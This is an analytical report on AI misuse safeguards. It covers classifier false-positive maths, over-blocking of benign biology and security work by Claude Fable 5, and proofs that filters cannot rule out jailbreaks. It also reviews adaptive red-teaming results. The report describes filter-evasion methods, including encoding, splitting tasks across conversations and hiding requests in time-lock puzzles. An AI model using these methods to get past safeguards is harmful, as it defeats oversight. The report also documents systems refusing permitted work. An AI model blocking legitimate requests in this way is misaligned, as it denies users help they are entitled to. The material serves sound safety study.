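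SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the chat model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, so they don't show which guardrail caused either change.

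## False alarms and where to set the threshold

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra mixed harmless biology requests with many that the system should have refused. Disallowed requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a tiny error rate on harmless messages can cause more false alarms than there are disallowed messages.

Take a million requests, of which 100 are disallowed. That is 0.01% of the traffic, somewhat less than the 0.017% of prompts in which OpenAI found hateful threats in 2022. A classifier that detects 99% of disallowed requests blocks 99 of them and misses one. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of its roughly 1,100 blocks are correct, or 9%. In general,

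precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of requests that are disallowed, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Halving f to 0.05% raises precision to about 17%. Raising d from 99% to 100% hardly matters, since precision goes from 9.0% to 9.1%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could stop only about one harmless request in 10,000.

The same classifier would have 99.9% precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmless and disallowed messages. High precision on a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often blocked customers have done anything wrong.

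Layering guardrails can increase false alarms. If two independent guardrails each wrongly stop 0.1% of harmless requests, together they stop nearly 0.2%. A cascade like Anthropic's avoids this because its second stage can clear the first stage's false alarms.

### What moving the threshold does

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so halving the false-positive rate without missing more disallowed requests requires a better classifier. The table shows this trade-off for an invented classifier that starts with the rates above and whose scores for harmless and disallowed requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The counts are for 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are disallowed.

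| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Disallowed requests missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 45 | 49% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.05% blocks 4,000 more harmless requests and catches 28 more disallowed ones, or about 140 false alarms for each extra catch. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% adds 10,000 false alarms for each extra catch. That ratio would be absurd for blocking insults, but it may be reasonable for blocking instructions that could start an epidemic.

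Attackers disguise harmful requests, which lowers their scores, so a stricter threshold catches more of them than you would expect from the table. A false alarm also does less damage if the user still gets an answer from a fallback model, which makes a stricter threshold easier to justify.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a system requests it should answer and counting how many it declines. The requests have to resemble harmful ones, or almost any model would pass. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts, many of which use alarming words innocently. It pairs them with 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, generated by language models. Models that rejected a larger share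 of toxic prompts generally also rejected more of these harmless ones.

Both collections date from a time when the chat model's own refusals were the main concern. Refusal training causes over-refusal when the model learns to refuse based on a word or subject instead of harm. To fix this, the developer has to retrain the model or change its instructions. A classifier causes over-refusal when it scores a harmless message above the threshold. The provider can raise the threshold in minutes, but that lets more disallowed messages through.

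With Claude Fable 5, the complete system can block far more harmless questions than the underlying model refuses. Anthropic's system card reports very low rates of over-refusal for the model in the areas its usage policy covers. An anonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the complete system 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The system blocked 43, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included all 15 in high-school biology, one of them on natural selection in giraffes, as well as 11 of 15 in virology, nine of 15 in college chemistry and eight of 15 in college medicine. The system blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

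The blocks appeared as error messages from the service rather than refusals written by the model, which suggests that the classifiers caused them. But the test is small, so its result for high-school biology is compatible with any true block rate above about 78%, and the higher block rate for high-school biology than for virology could easily be due to chance.

Professional model testers found the same concentration. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly in science. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the fallback rate was about 35%.

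### The safety margin

These blocks were largely deliberate. A provider can set the threshold where it thinks harmful requests begin, or set it lower and knowingly block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the gap between these two thresholds a safety margin, and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose that truly dangerous requests score above 0.6 and the provider sets the threshold at 0.2. A disguise that lowers a ransomware request from 0.9 to 0.4 would have got past a threshold of 0.6, but the request is still blocked at 0.2. A weaker disguise might lower a request from 0.3 to below 0.2, but the attacker would gain only something that the provider considered probably harmless anyway.

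In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains the classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing code that exploits a vulnerability, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
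| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; blocks are likely to be false positives |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, and that high-risk dual-use tasks are part of a security professional's daily work. When the guardrail blocks a penetration tester as Anthropic intends, the block isn't a false positive by the company's definition. False-positive counts therefore understate how much legitimate work the guardrail stops.

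### What a fallback costs the user

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than messages and includes correct blocks, so a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief was wrong to call it a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests would trigger one at least once. The average also doesn't show how much the rate varies between users. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, while a biologist might trigger one with almost every request.

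When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to the most recent Opus model, but the API by default blocks the request and gives a category for the reason. A business using the API gets an answer only if its developers have opted in to a fallback or written software that retries on another model.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8's correct answers accounted for the 38-point difference, so users lost little from the fallback on exam questions. They may lose more on long projects. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. But the diverted tasks were different ones and may have been harder.

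Anthropic's main defence was that broad classifiers let it release Fable 5 sooner, because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. App users whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 still got the best public model Anthropic would have offered without the release. This defence is fair for users who choose Fable 5 for general work and only occasionally trigger a classifier, but it is weaker for those who want the stronger model specifically for biology or security.

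### Complaints from security professionals

According to SC Media, public reports from researchers appeared to confirm that Fable 5 blocked benign tasks. The researchers included Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team. The practitioner in SecurityBrief said terms central to routine defence, such as CVEs (the catalogue numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities), frequently triggered the fallback. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

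Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks raised the opposite concern, telling SC Media that the protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", which would slow attackers down but probably not stop those with time, money and motivation. If he is right, the protections delay attacks more than they prevent them, and whether the false alarms are worth accepting depends on what the provider does with the extra time.

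After the June suspension, Anthropic first made its cybersecurity screening stricter by adding a classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It accepted the extra false alarms even though it regarded the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work.

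Anthropic relaxed the rules in September with Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company promised users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to an Opus model.

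### The August biology update

For Fable 5, Anthropic decided that blocking a narrow set of requests about biological weapons was no longer enough, partly because the model could now do laboratory planning and design work. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use that virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

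On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Staff had consulted internal and external experts, rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version triggered about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. Students and people with questions about symptoms benefited most, and clinicians could also get more help.

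If an 85% cut applied to the 1,000 false alarms in the example at the start of this section, and the classifier still detected 99% of disallowed requests, 150 false alarms would remain and the share of blocks that were correct would rise from 9% to 40%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it hasn't published a miss rate. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement it described the figure as a reduction in blocks on harmless elementary biology and medical questions.

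After the update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In dual-use work, legitimate and harmful requests are hard to tell apart by their content. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

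Anthropic offers access programmes for professionals it has vetted. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that the company recently expanded these programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, while the general version keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Vetting lowers π, the share of disallowed requests, so a provider can relax the threshold for the vetted group and let through fewer attacks than if it relaxed the threshold for everyone.

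### Visible and hidden limits

Users can complain about a fallback they see, and the anonymous exam test was possible only because the blocks were visible. But Anthropic initially hid its limits on help with building frontier AI models. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), these limits covered work such as designing specialised chips or systems for training. Anthropic could apply them by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (which shift the model's activations in a chosen direction), or using a small amount of extra fine-tuning. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement left them out, although it listed the other areas and promised to inform users of every fallback.

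Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use filters that notify the user, even oversensitive ones. But Lambert objected to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade these requests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. Neyshabur complained that the policy would hold back people who develop AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

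Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's technical case for secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) adds that a slightly worse answer gives automated attacks no clear signal to learn from.

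The essay still argues against the policy. Users cannot report false positives they cannot detect, so Anthropic would lose the feedback that helped it improve earlier classifiers. The limits could also expand without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. Many safety researchers do work that resembles frontier development, and those the essay's author spoke to could not tell whether the limits would affect them. The essay also asks why, if hidden limits resist attack better, Anthropic did not use them for cybersecurity and biology, where the potential harm seems greater. Anthropic's explanation did not address this.

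The most serious harm is probably the loss of trust. A limit that affects only 0.03% of traffic can make far more people doubt the answers they get, because nobody can check whether a bad answer was deliberate. Outsiders could not verify the 0.03% figure either.

Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card to match on 11 June. It warned that users might see more false positives because of the change. One reader of the essay soon reported a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the answer was good enough that they wouldn't have detected the switch without the notice.

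Anthropic kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it by saying that its terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing systems and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use the model to improve their chips. Making the restriction visible does not answer critics such as Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying others the same help.

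## Proofs about what training and filtering cannot do

Better training and stricter thresholds reduce the number of jailbreaks that work, but testing cannot show that none remain. Three groups of theorists have proved, each for a simplified version of the problem, that no training method or filter can rule out jailbreaks completely. How much these proofs matter to a provider depends on the simplifications.

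### Unwanted behaviour that training leaves possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models that training has made unlikely, but not unable, to misbehave. They treat such a model as a mixture of two text generators:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s).

The idea is that pretraining text comes from many kinds of source and the model learns to imitate them all. P(s), the probability that the model gives to a passage s, combines a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The weight of the bad component before any prompt is α. In this picture, successful safety training makes α small.

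A prompt changes the weights, because the model favours the component more likely to have produced the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the bad component after prompt s is

α(s) = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)].

Suppose α is 0.001 and an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. The odds of the bad component start at 1 to 999, and each sentence multiplies them by ten. Its weight is about 1% after one sentence, 50% after three, and 99% after five.

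The theorem requires the two components to remain distinguishable. However much text the bad component has already written, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of its next sentence must average more than some constant β. Otherwise, further sentences might stop shifting the weights. The bad component must also behave badly after any prompt, with an average score of at most γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Some prompt with a length of

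(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. In the example, β is about 2.3, and a margin of 0.1 gives a length of 4.6, or five sentences. Reducing α a thousandfold, to one in a million, adds only three more. The proof constructs the prompt by letting the bad component write it, since its own sentences tend to raise its weight.

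Wolf and colleagues also proved versions of this result for models with more protection. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the length of the attack needed grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals raise the weight of the good component, so the attacker has to write more.

The researchers tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used that copy to write prompts. A few sentences made the original model disagreeable too, roughly as the formula predicted. The estimated β was about five times smaller for the version without RLHF. The researchers therefore conjectured that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

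The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model to contain a component that misbehaves consistently and recognisably. The experiments did not show that models contain such a component for help with weapons. A few sentences can establish a disagreeable manner, but useful instructions for a weapon also require knowledge.

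Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training which only changes the probabilities of answers leaves every harmful answer possible, and that filters with limited computation may miss some of them. In their tests, extra filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless.

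*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's weights can exactly meet one requirement for harmful inputs and a different one for harmless inputs. The proof assumes that the model computes a function so smooth that its values in one small region determine its values everywhere. The result rules out exact compliance but not a close approximation, which may be all a provider needs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best result that any training method could achieve with a given reward and starting model.

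### Meanings that no program can determine

A filter outside the model could catch outputs that training does not prevent. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that block text for its meaning, such as instructions for a crime, rather than for particular words. Its first argument concerns programs, which chat models often write, and rests on Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

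No guard program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever encrypt a victim's files. If one could, someone could take any harmless computation and add file encryption after it. The combined program would encrypt files if and only if the computation finished, so the guard could be used to determine whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every computation.

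Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) turned this argument into a general theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every finite text, an error-free guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This holds even if the guard sees the prompt or is itself a language model.

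The same paper explains why this limit may have little effect in practice. Real answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a guard with a complete list of the forbidden ones would make no errors. That list would be too long to write, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, but the obstacle is the amount of work rather than undecidability. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use. For any given distribution of answers, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted answers as rarely as the provider likes, although finding it may be infeasible.

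A provider can also sometimes check actions instead of text. A monitor that controls the computer can stop any program that is about to delete a file, even though no guard can correctly predict from the text of every possible program whether it will delete one.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a more sweeping claim by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced this as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. The published argument does not establish that. It shows that one cannot prove that every program which outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a certain length. A guardrail can recognise a prompt as harmful without proving anything about the length of such programs. The proof also uses a procedure that goes through all the forbidden prompts, which assumes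 that a program can identify them. Finally, a single rule that blocks every prompt would be useless but perfectly robust, which contradicts the claim NIST announced.

### Codes and permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to answers of limited length, so they prove another result that does. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the user can decode it. Any answer that looks harmless could then be an encoded forbidden text. A guard that reads only the answer and does not know the code must therefore either permit every answer or forbid every answer.

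The proof pairs forbidden texts with permitted ones and treats the pairing as the code. A real attacker would rarely know enough about the forbidden text to build such a pairing and would have to use a general-purpose code, whose output may look suspicious. The attacker also has to tell the model which code to use, usually in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result does not strictly apply to a guard that reads both prompt and answer, such as an exchange classifier.

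Their third argument, which needs no code, concerns users who split a harmful project into permissible requests in separate conversations, as in OpenAI's threat model. Ransomware, for example, includes a function that encrypts files, which a backup program might also need. In the extreme case, a system that permits only two answers can still leak a forbidden text, with one answer standing for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, which a provider could notice. In more realistic cases, the attacker must know which pieces to request and how to combine them, so this method helps experts more than novices.

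*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with 253 harmful tasks split into smaller steps. Three guard models, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, each labelled about 97% of the individual steps as benign, and people who checked a sample nearly always agreed. The guards were therefore mostly right about the text they received, and the harm came from combining the steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor that addresses this by reading all of a user's prompts so far and stopping when the probability of harmful intent crosses a threshold. The monitor cannot connect the steps if the user spreads them across several providers.

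### Puzzles that a fast filter cannot solve

Moderation classifiers usually use far less computation than the chat models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make some harmful prompts undetectable to any such filter. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a chat model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The result holds even if the filter's developer can test the model freely, but it assumes that the filter cannot read the model's weights or activations.

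The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. A common version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. In a tiny example with r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who does not know the primes has to square ten times to reach the solution, 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The remainder of 2¹⁰ after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, is 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. Anyone can factorise 77, but real puzzles use numbers far too large for that. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody without the primes can find a shortcut, even with many computers working in parallel.

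In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle takes longer to solve than the filter is allowed to run, but the chat model has enough time. The puzzle and the encrypted request would look suspicious as a long string of digits, so the attacker hides them in an ordinary-looking prompt. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, and the attacker generates the prompt with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those numbers. The filter receives what looks like a harmless question. The chat model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

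Ball and colleagues invented this chat model for the proof, so the theorem shows only that some possible model defeats every fast filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in applying the result to all filter-based systems. A model not built or trained to look for hidden puzzles would just answer the harmless question. The theorem matters more to a regulator who wants a single filter that works on any model without access to its internals. Ball and colleagues also point out that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, thieves used a flaw that people had considered theoretical to take more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum.

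The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% when the researchers encoded them. The experiment shows a gap in ability between guard and model, but it does not test the theorem because the researchers used simple codes rather than time-lock puzzles.

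Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer and may even compute more than the chat model. In this case, the harm becomes apparent only after a long computation on the answer, which in the proof takes exponentially longer than the model needs to write the answer. Someone who wants usable weapon instructions could not wait that long, so the theorem is closer to harms that emerge slowly, such as the paper's example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in a more general framework.

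### What a provider can still do

Providers can reply that they need to make attacks difficult, not impossible. Vassilev takes this view in NIST's announcement, where the stated goal is to make finding new exploits require more resources than attackers have. The proofs mostly leave this possible. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a successful prompt, but most of the effort lies in finding the right sentences, and the researchers had a fine-tuned copy of the model to write them. Dividing a task into harmless pieces takes expertise and time. The time-lock attack is an exception because making a puzzle takes so little work that the effort required would hardly protect a model that obeyed such puzzles.

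Whether making attacks harder is enough depends on how much damage a successful attack does. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the damage from a success. Suppose one use in 10 million comes from an attacker, who succeeds 1% of the time and causes $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, however rarely the guard makes mistakes with ordinary users.

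Another reply is that a guard can read the answer and the model's activations. Wolf and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chat model alone, so a separate filter could still block the bad answer. They also proved that generating n answers and choosing the best one lengthens the required attack by only (log n)/β sentences, or three sentences for 1,000 answers in the earlier example. But that method, unlike a filter, cannot reject every answer.

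The other two sets of proofs don't cover activations either. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) sets aside guards that read activations because activations are at best an indirect sign of what a text means and offer no clear guarantee. That is a fair objection to a promise of perfect security, but a provider can benefit from a probe that is only usually right. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards for ignoring activations. Ball and colleagues' result also supports using them, since a model that solves a hidden puzzle has to compute the forbidden request internally, where a probe might detect it, though no theorem guarantees that it would.

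The last objection is that disguising a request can make the answer worse. This counts most against the argument about codes, which assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made arithmetic errors, but expected that giving models tools to run programs would solve this. The time-lock proof avoids the problem because its model is built to recover the request exactly and then answer as usual. Wolf and colleagues' attack does not encode the request, though their theorem measures how badly the model behaves, not how accurate its answers are. Worse answers may also give little protection in practice, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most advanced models keep their abilities when jailbroken.

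## What expert testing of deployed systems has found

The proofs don't show how hard it is to break a real product, so providers and governments have to test. Red-teamers working with the providers supply most of the evidence, and a few outside researchers attack the products through the API as a customer would. Their results depend heavily on how they attack and what they count as a success.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

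In the cheapest test, testers send a model a fixed set of known attacks and count how many succeed. A company can use the same set to compare one model with the next, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. But developers can train their models on those attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker would change a method that failed.

An adaptive attack uses each response to improve the next attempt. The attacker tries several prompts, scores the results, updates the most promising prompts and repeats the process. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes by attacking 12 recent defences. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

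For each defence, the researchers chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. One method used the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and a third had a language model vary the best attacks found so far. These are the results for ten of the defences:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
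|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Above 90% for each |
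| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. PIGuard performed best of the four classifiers, but its results also differ widely between tests. It caught 92.1% of prompt injections in Waibl and colleagues' fixed test.

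The conditions favoured the attackers. They had as much computing power as they wanted, their accounts were not banned, and their search for attacks on the classifiers used each classifier's confidence score, which a hosted service would hide. Most of the defences also target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. A success rate above 90% therefore does not predict how often attacks would succeed against a commercial chat service. The experiment does show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

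The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% figure reflects the group's combined success, not a typical attacker's. The combined figure is still the relevant one for a public product, because one person can publish a method that others can copy.

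### Who grades the answers

Human reviewers are slow, so most large tests use a language model to judge whether an answer is disallowed. Nasr and colleagues warn that these graders are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as the guards, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

In a test of three Claude models, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models from five companies judge whether 6,840 apparent jailbreaks were harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20.0% harmful. Using the first grader instead of the second could therefore have more than tripled the reported success rate.

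Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five models judged it harmful. By that standard, 5.76% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. The rate would have been 10.39% if one vote had been enough and 1.37% if all five had been required. Opus 4.8 looks less robust than Claude Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but more robust if three or more are required.

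Graders also have to read the whole answer, because the first lines can make a harmful answer look safe. In a sample of confirmed jailbreaks that Franco read, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the user had asked for.

Cybersecurity testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking what happened instead of what the model wrote. Anthropic gives the attacker a goal, such as encrypting a folder, inside an isolated computer system, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Biology testers can't safely do the same, because they would have to follow the instructions for a weapon to see whether those instructions work.

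### Answers that get through but are wrong

An answer that gets past every guardrail may still be poor. In one test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a science benchmark under normal conditions. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that disguised the text and to 49% under another. Models make more mistakes when they have to decode a request or write their answer in a disguised form.

These losses compound over a long project. If someone needs five correct answers in a row and errors are independent, the chance of getting them is 22% at normal accuracy (0.742⁵), 2.8% under the milder attack and 0.35% under the harsher one. A success rate that counts only whether the model complied therefore overstates the danger from such attacks.

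But providers can't rely on this effect, because it depends on the attack. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. An expert who has found several ways past a guardrail can use the one that degrades the answers least.

### Expert effort and the UK institute's findings

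If skilled attackers eventually break every system, the share of successful attacks is a poor measure of which system is harder to break. The UK institute therefore also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

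The two figures measure rather different kinds of work. The red-teamer found and applied an already public weakness in the first system, while the second required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak, but expert hours measure only how long it takes to discover one. Once somebody publishes the method, the next attacker may again need only ten minutes. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it shows what a provider can achieve but not how the industry as a whole has improved.

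Progress was much less even across other systems and subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems released at about the same time as the best-defended ones. The institute also found it much easier to jailbreak a model on subjects other than biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Protection varies by subject partly because a provider may build an extra monitor for just one, and partly because a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying customers.

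To check whether more capable models resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public contest on AI agents. In a linear fit, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a weak correlation of about 0.31 in size. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences.

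### Tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic worked hard on the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5, and the model's system card describes the tests in unusual detail. The company expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading red-teamers, but did not expect them to be perfect.

The testers used offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that failing a task would reflect the guardrails rather than a lack of skill. For its internal test, it built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. The attacker could exchange up to 400 turns with the target model. After being blocked, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, which let it break a task into smaller pieces.

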